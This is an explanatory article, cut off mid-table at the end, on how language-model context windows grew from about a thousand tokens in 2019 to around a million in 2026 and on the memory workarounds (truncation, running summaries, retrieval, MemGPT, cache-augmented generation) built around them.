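# Context-window growth in large language models and the need for memory, summarisation and compaction

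## What a context window is and how it grew

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Context windows held about 750 words in 2019 and about 3,000 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On the leading models of late 2026, they hold around 750,000.

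While context windows were small, developers built techniques to work around the limit. Some programs cut off the oldest part of a conversation or had a model summarise it. Others searched a large collection for the few passages relevant to a question, or saved notes to files that a later session could open. Engineers and researchers now disagree about how much larger windows reduce the need for these techniques, and the answer depends partly on what a window is and what made it grow.

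### Tokens, and what counts towards the window

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A small program that comes with the model, called a tokeniser, splits the text into these tokens. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 words. A line of program code takes about ten tokens.

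Context windows are hard to compare by token count because tokenisers differ. According to Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*, a guide from a company that sells software for shortening model inputs, the tokeniser in Anthropic's Claude models since Opus 4.7 can turn the same text into up to 35 per cent more tokens than the older one did. Text that comes to a million tokens with the new tokeniser may be only about 740,000 with the old one.

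A context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, meaning a single request and its reply. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents all count towards it, and usually the reply does too. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, the sum of a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text also uses part of the window. 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that the input, reasoning and answer in Google's Gemini 4 Argon share one window of about a million tokens.

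The software that runs a model may set a lower limit than the advertised context window. Microsoft's Foundry service capped Claude Opus 4.8 at 200,000 tokens while Anthropic's own service allowed a million. In January 2025, the programmer Simon Willison gave about 63,000 tokens of code to a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that accepts a million, and the model described only the last file. Ollama, the program that ran the model, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens, so the rest of the code never reached the model.

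### Why a chat sends everything again

A model keeps no record of a call once it has replied. Training sets its weights, and a conversation does not change them. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier message only because the program around the model sends the whole conversation again with each new message, and the model reads it from the beginning.

If each question runs to 100 tokens and each answer to 400, the first call sends 100 tokens, the second 600 and the third 1,100. The hundredth sends 49,600, nearly all of it text that the model has already processed dozens of times. A window of 4,000 tokens holds only eight such exchanges. Some developers now keep the history on their own servers and add it to each call, so the customer doesn't have to send it, but the model still has to process all of it. When a chatbot seems to recall last week's conversation, a program outside the model has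 put text about that conversation into the window.

The history grows much faster for an agent, a model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web search or a test program, and reads their results until a task is done. Morph estimates that the history alone can exceed 150,000 tokens by the fiftieth tool call.

The model uses this text through a mechanism called attention. For every token, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares the latest token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and mixes their values in proportion to how well each key matches. This lets the model connect a pronoun near the end of a page to a name near the top.

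Adding new text at the end does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model stores them in a KV cache (for "key" and "value") instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is one reason long inputs need so much memory and cost so much to serve. The number of comparisons grows faster. With standard attention, each of the model's many attention units makes about half a million comparisons to read 1,000 tokens and about half a trillion to read a million.

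### Window sizes from 2019 to 2026

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu, Child and colleagues, 2019) gives the size of GPT-2's context window, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) gives GPT-3's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has compiled rounded figures for more than a hundred model versions from 2023 to mid-2025. It dates each version separately, so it lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 under June 2023, although OpenAI had released both in March.

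For late 2026, the developers' own figures cover the models just before the newest ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the same number for that model. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra match those for GPT-6.2 Astra in TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The figure for DeepSeek V4.1 comes only from Morph. The release dates of the Google and Anthropic models come from the companies' announcements, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

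| Date | Model | Window in tokens | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1,024 | Radford and colleagues |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 | Brown and colleagues |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 4,000; 16,000 from June | Epoch AI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8,000 or 32,000 | Epoch AI |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 100,000 | Epoch AI |
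| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | Epoch AI |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1 million in limited preview, 128,000 for others | Willison |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2 million | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10 million, as advertised | Willison |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 1,047,576 | Willison |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 1 million in beta, up from 200,000 | Willison |
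| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,048,576 | Morph |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1 million | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 | TrustList |
| On sale in November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 1 million | Morph |

Google described a million tokens as about 700,000 words (seven novels) or an hour of video. Context windows grew in jumps, such as the 34-fold increase from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which took 30,720 tokens of input, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took 1,048,576. Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's document assistant NotebookLM, recalled in November 2024 that the window held about 1,500 words when the team began in the summer of 2022 and now held up to 1.5 million.

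### Why a model could not simply take longer text

Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens. A query matches each key equally well however the keys are shuffled, so a model with no other information would have trouble telling "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It also needs some marker of each token's position.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 tracked the position of each token with a table that had one row of numbers per position. The model learned these rows during training and added each one to the numbers representing the token at that position. GPT-2's table had 1,024 rows and GPT-3's had 2,048, so GPT-3 had no row for a token at position 2,049. To lengthen the window, engineers would have had to add rows and train them on texts long enough to reach those positions.

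*RoFormer* (Su, Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary position embedding, which avoids the table by computing the mark from a formula. Developers of open models widely adopted it. The method groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as the coordinates of a point on a plane. Before comparing a query with a key, the model rotates each point about the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a token at position m, pair number i turns through m × θᵢ, where θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d), d is the length of the query, and i counts up from zero. The first pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the score depends on the difference between the two rotations, (m − n) × θᵢ, which reflects how far apart the tokens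 are.

A rotary model computes positions with a formula instead of looking them up in a fixed-length table, so it will accept text of any length. It may still handle that text badly. Meta's first LLaMA models trained on 2,048 tokens at a time, and over that span the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns through only about 12 degrees. By token 32,768 it has turned through about 188 degrees. That pair never reached such angles in training, so the model's predictions become very poor.

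Chen, Wong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, squeezed the new positions into the old range. To let a model trained on L tokens read L′, they multiplied every position by L/L′ before the rotation. Going from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens makes that factor one sixteenth, so token 32,000 gets the angles of position 2,000, which is within the range the model was trained on. Neighbouring tokens then lie a sixteenth of a step apart, closer than any in the original training. The LLaMA models adjusted to this after fewer than 1,000 steps of further training, far less than training a new model from scratch takes.

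Even when the angles are familiar, a model needs long training examples to learn to use information 30,000 tokens back. Xiong, Liu, Molybog and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, continued training Llama 2 on another 400 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 32,768, and slowed the rotations by raising the constant in the formula from 10,000 to a million. Meta later made training on long sequences a normal part of its process. Llama 3.1 trained mostly on sequences of 8,000 tokens, then went through a further stage that extended its window to 128,000. Epoch AI lists a window of 8,000 tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1 three months later.

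Alibaba's Qwen team extended its models' context window from 128,000 to a million tokens in January 2025 with a method called Dual Chunk Attention. It divides a long text into chunks and renumbers positions so that tokens never seem farther apart than they did in training. On ordinary software, which lacked the method, the new models could lose accuracy beyond 262,144 tokens.

Llama 4 Scout's stated context window is ten million tokens, but Meta trained it on at most 256,000 tokens at a time and relied on the model to generalise to inputs forty times as long. Morph knows of no published benchmark in which Scout's quality holds up anywhere near ten million tokens. The figure reflects what the position encoding permits and is weak evidence of anything more.

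### Growth since mid-2023

OpenAI's longest window grew 32-fold in the four years between GPT-2 and the larger version of GPT-4, a little more than doubling each year. Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows have grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, and that the length of input over which leading models stay accurate has risen even faster.

The estimate needs some care, because Epoch AI's data stop in June 2025 and the rate depends a good deal on the starting point. Growth was about 24-fold a year from GPT-4's 32,000 tokens in June 2023 to Scout's ten million in April 2025, but about 14-fold if measured from Claude 2's 100,000 a month after GPT-4's. Epoch AI also marks as "frontier" some models with windows far shorter than the longest of their day, such as Llama 2, which had 4,000 tokens and came out a week after Claude 2. Its trend therefore seems to follow a broad leading group,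 not just the record holder.

The record context window grew at close to the 30-fold annual pace for one period. It rose 20-fold in ten and a half months, from 100,000 tokens with Claude 2 in July 2023 to two million with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. The same pace over the next ten and a half months would have produced a window of nearly 40 million tokens, but Llama 4 Scout nominally reached ten million.

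The largest advertised window stopped growing after Scout. A late November 2026 version of Morph's guide still lists Scout's as the largest of any model. At thirty-fold growth a year from Scout's figure, the largest window would have passed two billion tokens by then.

Since mid-2025, other developers have been catching up. Anthropic opened a million-token window on Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, at first only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit, and made it generally available on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. By June 2026 Morph counted thirteen models with a million tokens or more, but cheaper models still had less, with 200,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 400,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. In November the cheapest current models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, had about a million as well. Million-token windows spread more gradually than AI Central's newsletter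 *The million token models* suggests. It places the end of the race in early 2026, with five leading models reaching a million tokens in a single quarter, but one of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025, and Google had offered a million tokens to some customers in February 2024.

Some context windows shrank in later models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of two million tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had one million, and Gemini 4 Argon also has one million. OpenAI followed the million-token GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2, which had a 400,000-token window according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

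The million-token limit looks more like a commercial choice than a constraint of position encoding, since Scout accepts ten million tokens. Anthropic said in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could take inputs of more than a million tokens, but it sold them with a 200,000-token window and reserved the longer one for select customers. OpenAI still charges double for input to GPT-6.2 Astra once a request passes 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of its advertised window.

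## What was built when windows held a few thousand tokens

At launch, ChatGPT had a window of about 4,000 tokens, enough for around sixty short messages. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) calculated the number of messages in *MemGPT* by reserving 1,000 tokens for the developer's instructions and allowing about 50 for each message. Novels, company files and conversations that ran for weeks were far too long to fit. By the end of 2023, the more elaborate systems combined deletion, summaries and search to work around this limit.

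### Dropping the oldest turns

The simplest program counts the tokens before each call and, if the conversation no longer fits, deletes messages from the beginning until it does. Engineers call this truncation, or a sliding window. It takes a few lines of code and no extra calls to the model. The model then answers as if the deleted messages had never existed. Ollama's default limit truncated Simon Willison's code in this way.

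Xu, Szlam and Weston noted in *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021) that two chatbots from 2020, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, cut their input to 128 tokens, or about 96 words. The conversations they collected for their own tests averaged 1,614 tokens, so BlenderBot would have received only the last 8 per cent of a typical one.

### Keeping a running summary

A program can ask a model to condense old messages instead of deleting them. After each exchange, it sends the model the existing summary and the newest lines and asks for a new summary that covers both. The next call contains the instructions, the summary, perhaps a few recent messages, and the user's new question. LangChain, a software library for building programs around language models, offered this as a ready-made component, which its *Conversation summary memory* recommended for long conversations whose full text would take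 up too many tokens. LangChain has since deprecated the component, but the programs that run today's agents do something similar when they compact a long history.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, updated the summary after each session of a conversation. If Sᵢ is the latest session, Mᵢ₋₁ the old summary and P the instruction, the new summary is

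Mᵢ = LLM(Sᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁, P).

The instruction capped the summary at 20 sentences. Each version depends only on the latest session and the previous version, so a detail that one update leaves out cannot come back. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls this gradual loss "summarization drift". In its example, an agent's instruction never to call the production database directly might survive one round of summarising but vanish by the third.

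Wang and colleagues tested the method on chats of five sessions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 100. ChatGPT averaged 75.3 when it read the whole history and 82.4 when it read the summary and the current session. None of these chats exceeded 4,000 tokens, so the whole history already fitted in the window and the gain cannot have come from making room. The researchers think the summary helped because a model can use a short, coherent account more easily than scattered remarks.

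The evidence for this is mixed. Human raters gave the summary version 1.45 for consistency on a scale from 0 to 2, against 1.32. Its replies were also about 15 tokens longer than those of a model without memory, which may have raised their scores when GPT-4 was the judge. The summary raised the coherence score by 11 points for a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window, but by only 3.4 points, from 87.7 to 91.1, for GPT-4o, a stronger model.

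The researchers also checked 100 summaries by hand and found invented facts in 2.7 per cent of the content, wrong relationships in 3.2 per cent and missing details in 3.9 per cent. In one chat the user recommended a documentary, *The Social Dilemma*, but the summary recorded only that the user enjoyed watching TV, reading and listening to music.

### Summarising a book in layers

A running summary works through a text in order. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built a tree of summaries instead. They used GPT-3, whose window held 2,048 tokens. The books in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words, enough to fill about 65 windows.

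A program cut a book into short sections, and GPT-3 condensed each to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The program then joined about ten neighbouring summaries at a time and had GPT-3 summarise them, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. Each call also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to give the model some idea of what had come before.

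The project's main purpose was to help people supervise a model on work too long for them to check. Someone judging one step had to read only a few pages, whereas feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. A reader could also trace a doubtful claim in the final summary down the tree to the original passage.

To test the method, the researchers took 40 popular books from 2020 and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, but their average was well below that of the human summaries. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any individual step, because errors at each level carried over into the next.

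Some mistakes came from the method itself. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Mystery novels pose a similar problem, since a clue may look trivial until the last chapter and be left out of the lowest-level summaries. A slow build-up of love or resentment may also be lost if each sign of it is too small for a chapter summary.

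Wu and colleagues also had a second model answer questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. Its best score was 21.6 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. An earlier, much smaller system that searched the original text for relevant passages scored 32.0.

### Searching a store of text

That earlier system belonged to a line of work on retrieval. The best-known version is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They were trying to address models' limited knowledge. A model's weights hold only what it learned in training, and it is hard to correct a single fact in them or see where an answer came from.

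They divided the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network converted each passage z into a list of numbers, d(z), and another converted a question x into a list of the same length, q(x). The probability of choosing a passage rose with how well the two lists matched:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)).

For each question the program fetched the best-matching passages, typically five or ten. A language model called BART read the question together with each passage. In the simpler of two versions, the system weighted the probability of each possible answer by the passage's own probability and added the results:

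p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z).

Later systems usually put all the passages into one input and leave the weighing to the model.

On Natural Questions, a test built from real search queries, RAG gave the exact answer 44.5 per cent of the time. T5 scored 34.5 per cent without retrieval, even though it had 11 billion parameters and BART, the model RAG used to generate answers, had 400 million.

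Lewis and colleagues then showed that replacing the system's text collection could update its answers without retraining. They asked about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. Using Wikipedia from the matching year, the system named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's Wikipedia, it named 12 per cent and 4 per cent, respectively.

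The collection's 2.1 billion words would come to about 2.8 billion tokens, so even today's million-token windows would hold less than a two-thousandth of it. Later comparisons between retrieval and long windows concern much smaller collections.

### One conversation under three methods

A made-up example shows how the methods differ. A user has spent weeks planning a holiday in Portugal for six people with a chatbot that has a 4,096-token window. The conversation has reached 60,000 tokens (120 exchanges of 500 tokens each) when the user asks another question, which takes 100 tokens. The developer's instructions take 300 and the program reserves 400 for the reply, leaving 3,296 for the history.

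With truncation, the model receives the last six exchanges, which make up 5 per cent of the conversation. With a running summary, it might receive the last five exchanges and a 750-token summary, each token of which stands for about 77 tokens of conversation. With retrieval, it might receive the last three exchanges and the three earlier ones that best match the question.

Suppose the user early on gave the dates as 3 to 17 May and mentioned that Ana, one of the travellers, had a bad knee. Later the user booked a hotel in Porto at €142 a night, then asked to push everything back a week. They also chose a fourth-floor flat in Lisbon with no lift. In the past few minutes they settled on a restaurant for the last night.

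| Question | Truncation | Running summary | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant did we pick for the last night? | Right | Right | Right |
| What does the Porto hotel cost a night? | Wrong: the booking is outside the window | Probably wrong: the summary mentions the hotel but may drop the price | Right |
| What dates are we travelling? | Wrong | Right, if the summary took in the change | Probably wrong: the search finds "3 to 17 May" and misses "push everything back a week" |
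| Is anything in the plan a problem for Ana? | Wrong | Probably wrong: the summary may keep the knee but not the missing lift | Probably wrong: the search finds the knee but not the flat |

A model that lacks the answer may report that or may guess. Retrieval works well when the question resembles the passage that answers it, and a summary works well for facts that changed during the conversation. Answering the question about Ana requires combining two remarks that seem unrelated until the question is asked. All three methods are likely to fail on it, although the whole conversation would fill only 6 per cent of a million-token window.

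### Chats that resume after days

Xu and colleagues compared the same three approaches on conversations that people leave and later resume. They paid crowdworkers to chat in character over up to five sessions, as if hours or days had passed between them. Other workers summarised each session. The researchers then trained BlenderBot on the resulting data. They lengthened its window from 128 tokens to 1,024 by adding rows to its position table and training those too.

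One version of the chatbot truncated the conversation history. Another searched the earlier sessions for relevant text. In a third, a separate model wrote a sentence about anything worth remembering in each new message and added it to a store the chatbot could search. Unlike a running summary, this store kept its old entries as it grew.

The researchers measured perplexity, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the words people actually wrote. On the opening message of a new session, the original BlenderBot scored 12.92. Training on the new conversations lowered that to 8.95 with the same 128-token limit, and extending the window to 1,024 tokens lowered it to 8.09. The best retrieval system reached 8.03, and stored summaries with retrieval reached 7.87. Most of the improvement came from training on suitable conversations. Retrieval added little because the 1,024-token window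 already held well over half of an average chat.

People who talked to the systems rated the original BlenderBot 3.14 out of 5, the version with a 1,024-token window 3.47, and the versions with stored summaries between 3.62 and 3.68. Each system had only about 80 conversations, and the researchers tested statistical significance only against the original BlenderBot, so the gap between the longer window and stored summaries could be due to chance. The summary versions brought up the other person's earlier topics more often, in up to 34 per cent of replies against 22.5 per cent for the 1,024-token version.

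### Choosing which memories to bring back

By 2023 some programs produced far more text than a chat does. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated town whose 25 characters ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each character had a memory stream, a list of short dated sentences recording everything it did or observed. The full list did not fit in the window, and Park and colleagues warned that it could also distract the model.

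"Generative Agents" describes two ways of fitting a simulated character's memories into a limited context window. The first was to summarise them all. When Isabella, a character who runs a café, was asked what she was passionate about, the summary produced a vague answer about events and keeping the place clean. When the program fetched selected memories instead, her answer mentioned making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

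To select memories, the program scored every entry in three ways:

- Recency began at 1 and shrank by half a per cent for each hour of game time since the program last fetched the entry.
- Importance was a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigned when it recorded the event. Tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date an 8.
- Relevance measured how closely the entry's meaning matched the current situation, using lists of numbers much as RAG does.

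The program rescaled each entry's scores to between 0 and 1, added them up, and put the highest-ranked entries into the window until it was full. Two or three times a day it also took the 100 latest entries and had the model draw general conclusions from them, such as that one character was devoted to his research. These "reflections" went into the same list and could come up in later searches.

The team interviewed the characters after two days of game time, and 100 people ranked the answers by believability. On a rating scale borrowed from online gaming, the full system scored 29.9, a version without reflections 26.9, and one with no access to the memory stream 21.2. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay and answered in character scored 23.0, lower than most versions of the system. These rankings measure how convincing the answers were, so they are only weak evidence of accurate recall.

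Retrieval also failed at times. A character named Tom remembered planning to discuss the election at Isabella's party but was unsure whether there was a party, because the search had found the entry about his plan and missed the one about the party. The two-day simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars in model calls.

### Paging text in and out of the window

In the systems above, a fixed procedure determined what entered the window. In MemGPT, Packer and colleagues gave the model much of that control. The design borrows from operating systems, which let a computer run programs larger than its working memory by moving data to and from the disk as needed. MemGPT treats the window as working memory and a database as the disk.

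The window has three parts. The first contains fixed instructions, including a description of the storage and the commands for using it. The second contains notes on key facts, which the model can edit only through those commands. The third is a queue of recent messages, which begins with a summary of messages already removed from it. The program saves every message to the database as it arrives.

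When the window is about 70 per cent full, the program inserts a warning, and the model can copy anything important into its notes or long-term storage. When the window fills up, the program removes the older messages, around half a window's worth, and has the model write a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in the database, where the model can still search for them. The program returns search results a page at a time so that they do not overflow the window.

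Packer and colleagues asked questions that depended on a detail from one of five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent correctly on its own and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT. The comparison is less informative than these scores suggest, because GPT-4 on its own received only a lossy summary of the earlier sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text. The chats came from Xu and colleagues' collection and had about a dozen messages per session, so they would have fitted easily into GPT-4's 8,192-token window. The test did not include a model that read the full chats. GPT-4 Turbo, which had a 128,000-token window, also received the summary and answered 35.3 per cent correctly.

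In another test, the model had to look up values in 140 pairs of random codes, where each value could itself be the key to another. The pairs filled about 8,000 tokens, roughly GPT-4's whole window. On its own, GPT-4's accuracy fell to zero once the chain had three links beyond the first lookup. With MemGPT, it still found the answer with four extra links, because it could look up one link at a time.

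MemGPT depended heavily on how well the model used its commands. GPT-3.5 used them poorly, and when answering questions from Wikipedia, even stronger models often stopped paging through search results before they reached the right article.

### Five needs

These systems have a common origin in small windows, but they served five different needs.

| System | Capacity | Accuracy | Cost | Persistence | Control |
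|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Running summary | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Layered book summaries | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Stored summaries of past chats | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Generative Agents' memory stream | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MemGPT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

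Every system described here provided capacity, meaning it made text fit in the window. Capacity is the only need that a larger window meets directly, up to the window's size.

Accuracy means getting better answers by choosing what the model reads. It can matter even when all the text fits in the window, as it did in the tests of running summaries and in the chain of codes.

Longer inputs cost more money and take more time to process. In the holiday example, sending the full history with each of the 120 exchanges would have meant processing about 3.6 million tokens in total, if the model processed every call afresh. Truncation would have cut that to about 400,000. Summaries and retrieval also shorten the input, but summaries need extra model calls and retrieval needs searches.

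Persistence means carrying information from one session to the next. A larger window does not provide this, because a program outside the model still has to store the information. Fortune (2024) reported that the memory feature OpenAI added to ChatGPT in February 2024 held only a couple of thousand tokens. OpenAI was already selling a model with a 128,000-token window, so the feature was clearly not meant to save space.

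Control means that people can see, correct and delete what a system keeps. RAG allowed this because its store was ordinary text that anyone could read and edit. ChatGPT's users could ask for a list of what it had remembered. Deletion is harder to get right when the same information is stored in several places. According to OpenAI, when a user stops ChatGPT from drawing on past chats, the information it gathered from them is deleted within 30 days, but the chats themselves stay in the user's history until the user deletes them.

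## The view that larger windows make these systems unnecessary

Some people who build language models see summaries, retrieval and external memory (notes and files outside the window) as stopgaps from when windows were small. The modest form of this view is that for many jobs all the text now fits, so a program no longer has to cut it up, summarise it or search it. The strong form is that windows will become so long that separate memory systems disappear.

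### The argument

Taken together, the statements of people who hold the view amount to this argument:

1. Summaries and search discard text before anyone knows which details a later question will need.
2. A model with the whole text in its window discards nothing.
3. Windows keep growing, and models keep getting better at using them.
4. So developers will need summaries, search and similar workarounds for fewer and fewer jobs, and perhaps eventually for none.

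The first step describes summaries well. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one summary had dropped a documentary's title long before anyone could ask about it. Retrieval is a less obvious case, because it keeps the original text and chooses passages only after the question arrives. But it still loses information beforehand, when the program converts each passage into a list of numbers. hamel.dev's *Beyond Naive RAG*, an annotated talk on search methods, describes this conversion as a compression that favours whatever mattered in the converter's training data, so it can work badly on specialised text.

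Search can also separate passages that belong together. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), from Subquadratic, which develops models for very long inputs, gives the example of a contract that defines a term on page 2, qualifies it on page 12 and makes an exception on page 46. A search for the term may return the definition without the exception.

Steven Johnson, a writer who works on Google's NotebookLM, tested a connection of this kind on his own unpublished history book. In *You Exist In The Long Context*, Johnson (2024) describes giving Gemini the manuscript and asking where the book built suspense by withholding information. The model picked out a passage in the preface about a suitcase in a basement and the sound of a ticking clock, and linked it to a bombing about two hundred pages later. The preface doesn't mention a bomb, so a search for the explosion could easily have missed the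 passage. This is an anecdote about one book, but Johnson, as its author, was in a good position to judge the answer.

### What Gemini 1.5 could do

The third step gained support in February 2024, when Pichai and Hassabis announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model*. They reported a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find one statement hidden in a long text. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 99 per cent of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Google also ran the model on up to ten million tokens in its research.

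In *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), Nikolay Savinov, who helped lead the work, says that the original plan was 128,000 tokens and that he proposed a million as an ambitious target. He also says that ten million was close to the "thermal limit" of Google's chips. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided not to release the ten-million-token version because it cost too much to run.

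Another test used Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google's researchers put a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences into the window, then asked the model to translate from English into Kalamang. It translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. At 500 tokens a page, the grammar alone would be about 250,000 tokens, more than the window of Claude 2.1, then Anthropic's newest model.

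The Kalamang result is better evidence for the view than the needle test. Translating a single sentence may depend on vocabulary from the dictionary and rules from several chapters of the grammar, and a search based on the English wording would have trouble finding those rules. However, the model keeps nothing between calls, so each new call had to include the materials again.

### Jobs that now fit

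Google turned these results into advice for developers. While Gemini 1.5 was current, Google's *Long context* page listed truncation, summaries, retrieval and filtering as strategies for small windows, but recommended starting by "just putting all of the tokens into the context window". Google Cloud's *Long context* page still has this wording. The current version of Google's page for Gemini developers is milder and says the older techniques are still valuable "in specific scenarios".

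Both versions make only the modest claim, and both mention that a model that finds one fact 99 per cent of the time does worse when it has to find several. Google estimates that retrieving 100 facts at 99 per cent accuracy would probably take 100 separate requests, each including the whole text. It recommends prompt caching, in which the provider stores the KV cache of a text and charges less to reuse it.

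In March 2026 Anthropic used stronger language. Its announcement, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, invited customers to load a whole codebase, thousands of pages of contracts or the full record of a long-running agent. It said that the engineering work, "lossy summarization" and "context clearing" (deleting old material, such as tool results, from the history) that such jobs used to require were "no longer needed". Anthropic also dropped its surcharge on long inputs, so a 900,000-token request costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one.

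That sentence makes sense as the modest claim, which covers only jobs that fit in a million tokens, although on its own it reads like the strong one. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised users of its coding agent, Claude Code, only "fewer compactions". It quoted a customer who had seen a 15 per cent fall, which means that customer still needed compaction 85 per cent as often as before.

For those jobs, the customers' accounts suggest a benefit. One described an agent that used more than 100,000 tokens searching logs, databases and code, then lost the details to compaction, after which the debugging went in circles. Another customer raised its agent's window from 200,000 tokens to 500,000 and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. Martin Alderson, a developer who tried the new window in a few sessions of about 500,000 tokens, suggested a possible reason. After compaction,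 a coding agent often has to reread the project's files because the summary lacks detail, and the files soon fill the window again. Anthropic chose the customers it quoted, and Alderson gave only a first impression, so these accounts do not show how common the benefit is.

Alderson expects larger windows to help legal and financial work more than software development. Programmers already divide code into modules that an agent can search and read separately, whereas a lawyer may need to compare the full text of hundreds of contracts.

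Some people in the retrieval business accept the modest claim too. LlamaIndex, a maker of retrieval software, tried Gemini 1.5 Pro before its release and agreed that most uses with small collections could fit in a window of one to ten million tokens. It expected long windows to simplify parts of retrieval, such as cutting documents into pieces. AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026) announces the end of the "mandatory" vector database, the store of number lists that many retrieval systems use, though developers could still choose to have one. Its author remembers having "no choice" but to search when windows held 4,000 tokens.

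### Preloading documents instead of searching them

Putting a whole collection in the window seems wasteful if the model has to process all of it again for every question. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Do RAG*, proposed a way round this called cache-augmented generation. The model reads the documents D once, and the program saves the resulting KV cache:

C = KV-Encode(D).

When a question q arrives, the program loads the cache and the model processes only the question before it answers:

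r = M(q | C).

After each answer, the program removes the question and answer from the end of the cache, so the next question starts from the documents alone. The program doesn't search for passages, so a search error can't leave one out.

Chan and colleagues tested this with the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has eight billion parameters and a 128,000-token window. They compared it with keyword search and with search by meaning, and each search gave the model between one and ten passages. The questions came from SQuAD, where one passage holds the answer, and HotPotQA, where the model has to combine several documents. The score measured how close each answer came to the correct one, with 1 as the highest. These are the HotPotQA results:

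| Size of collection | Score, preloaded | Best score with search | Time, preloaded | Time, keyword search (three passages) | Time, full text without a saved cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
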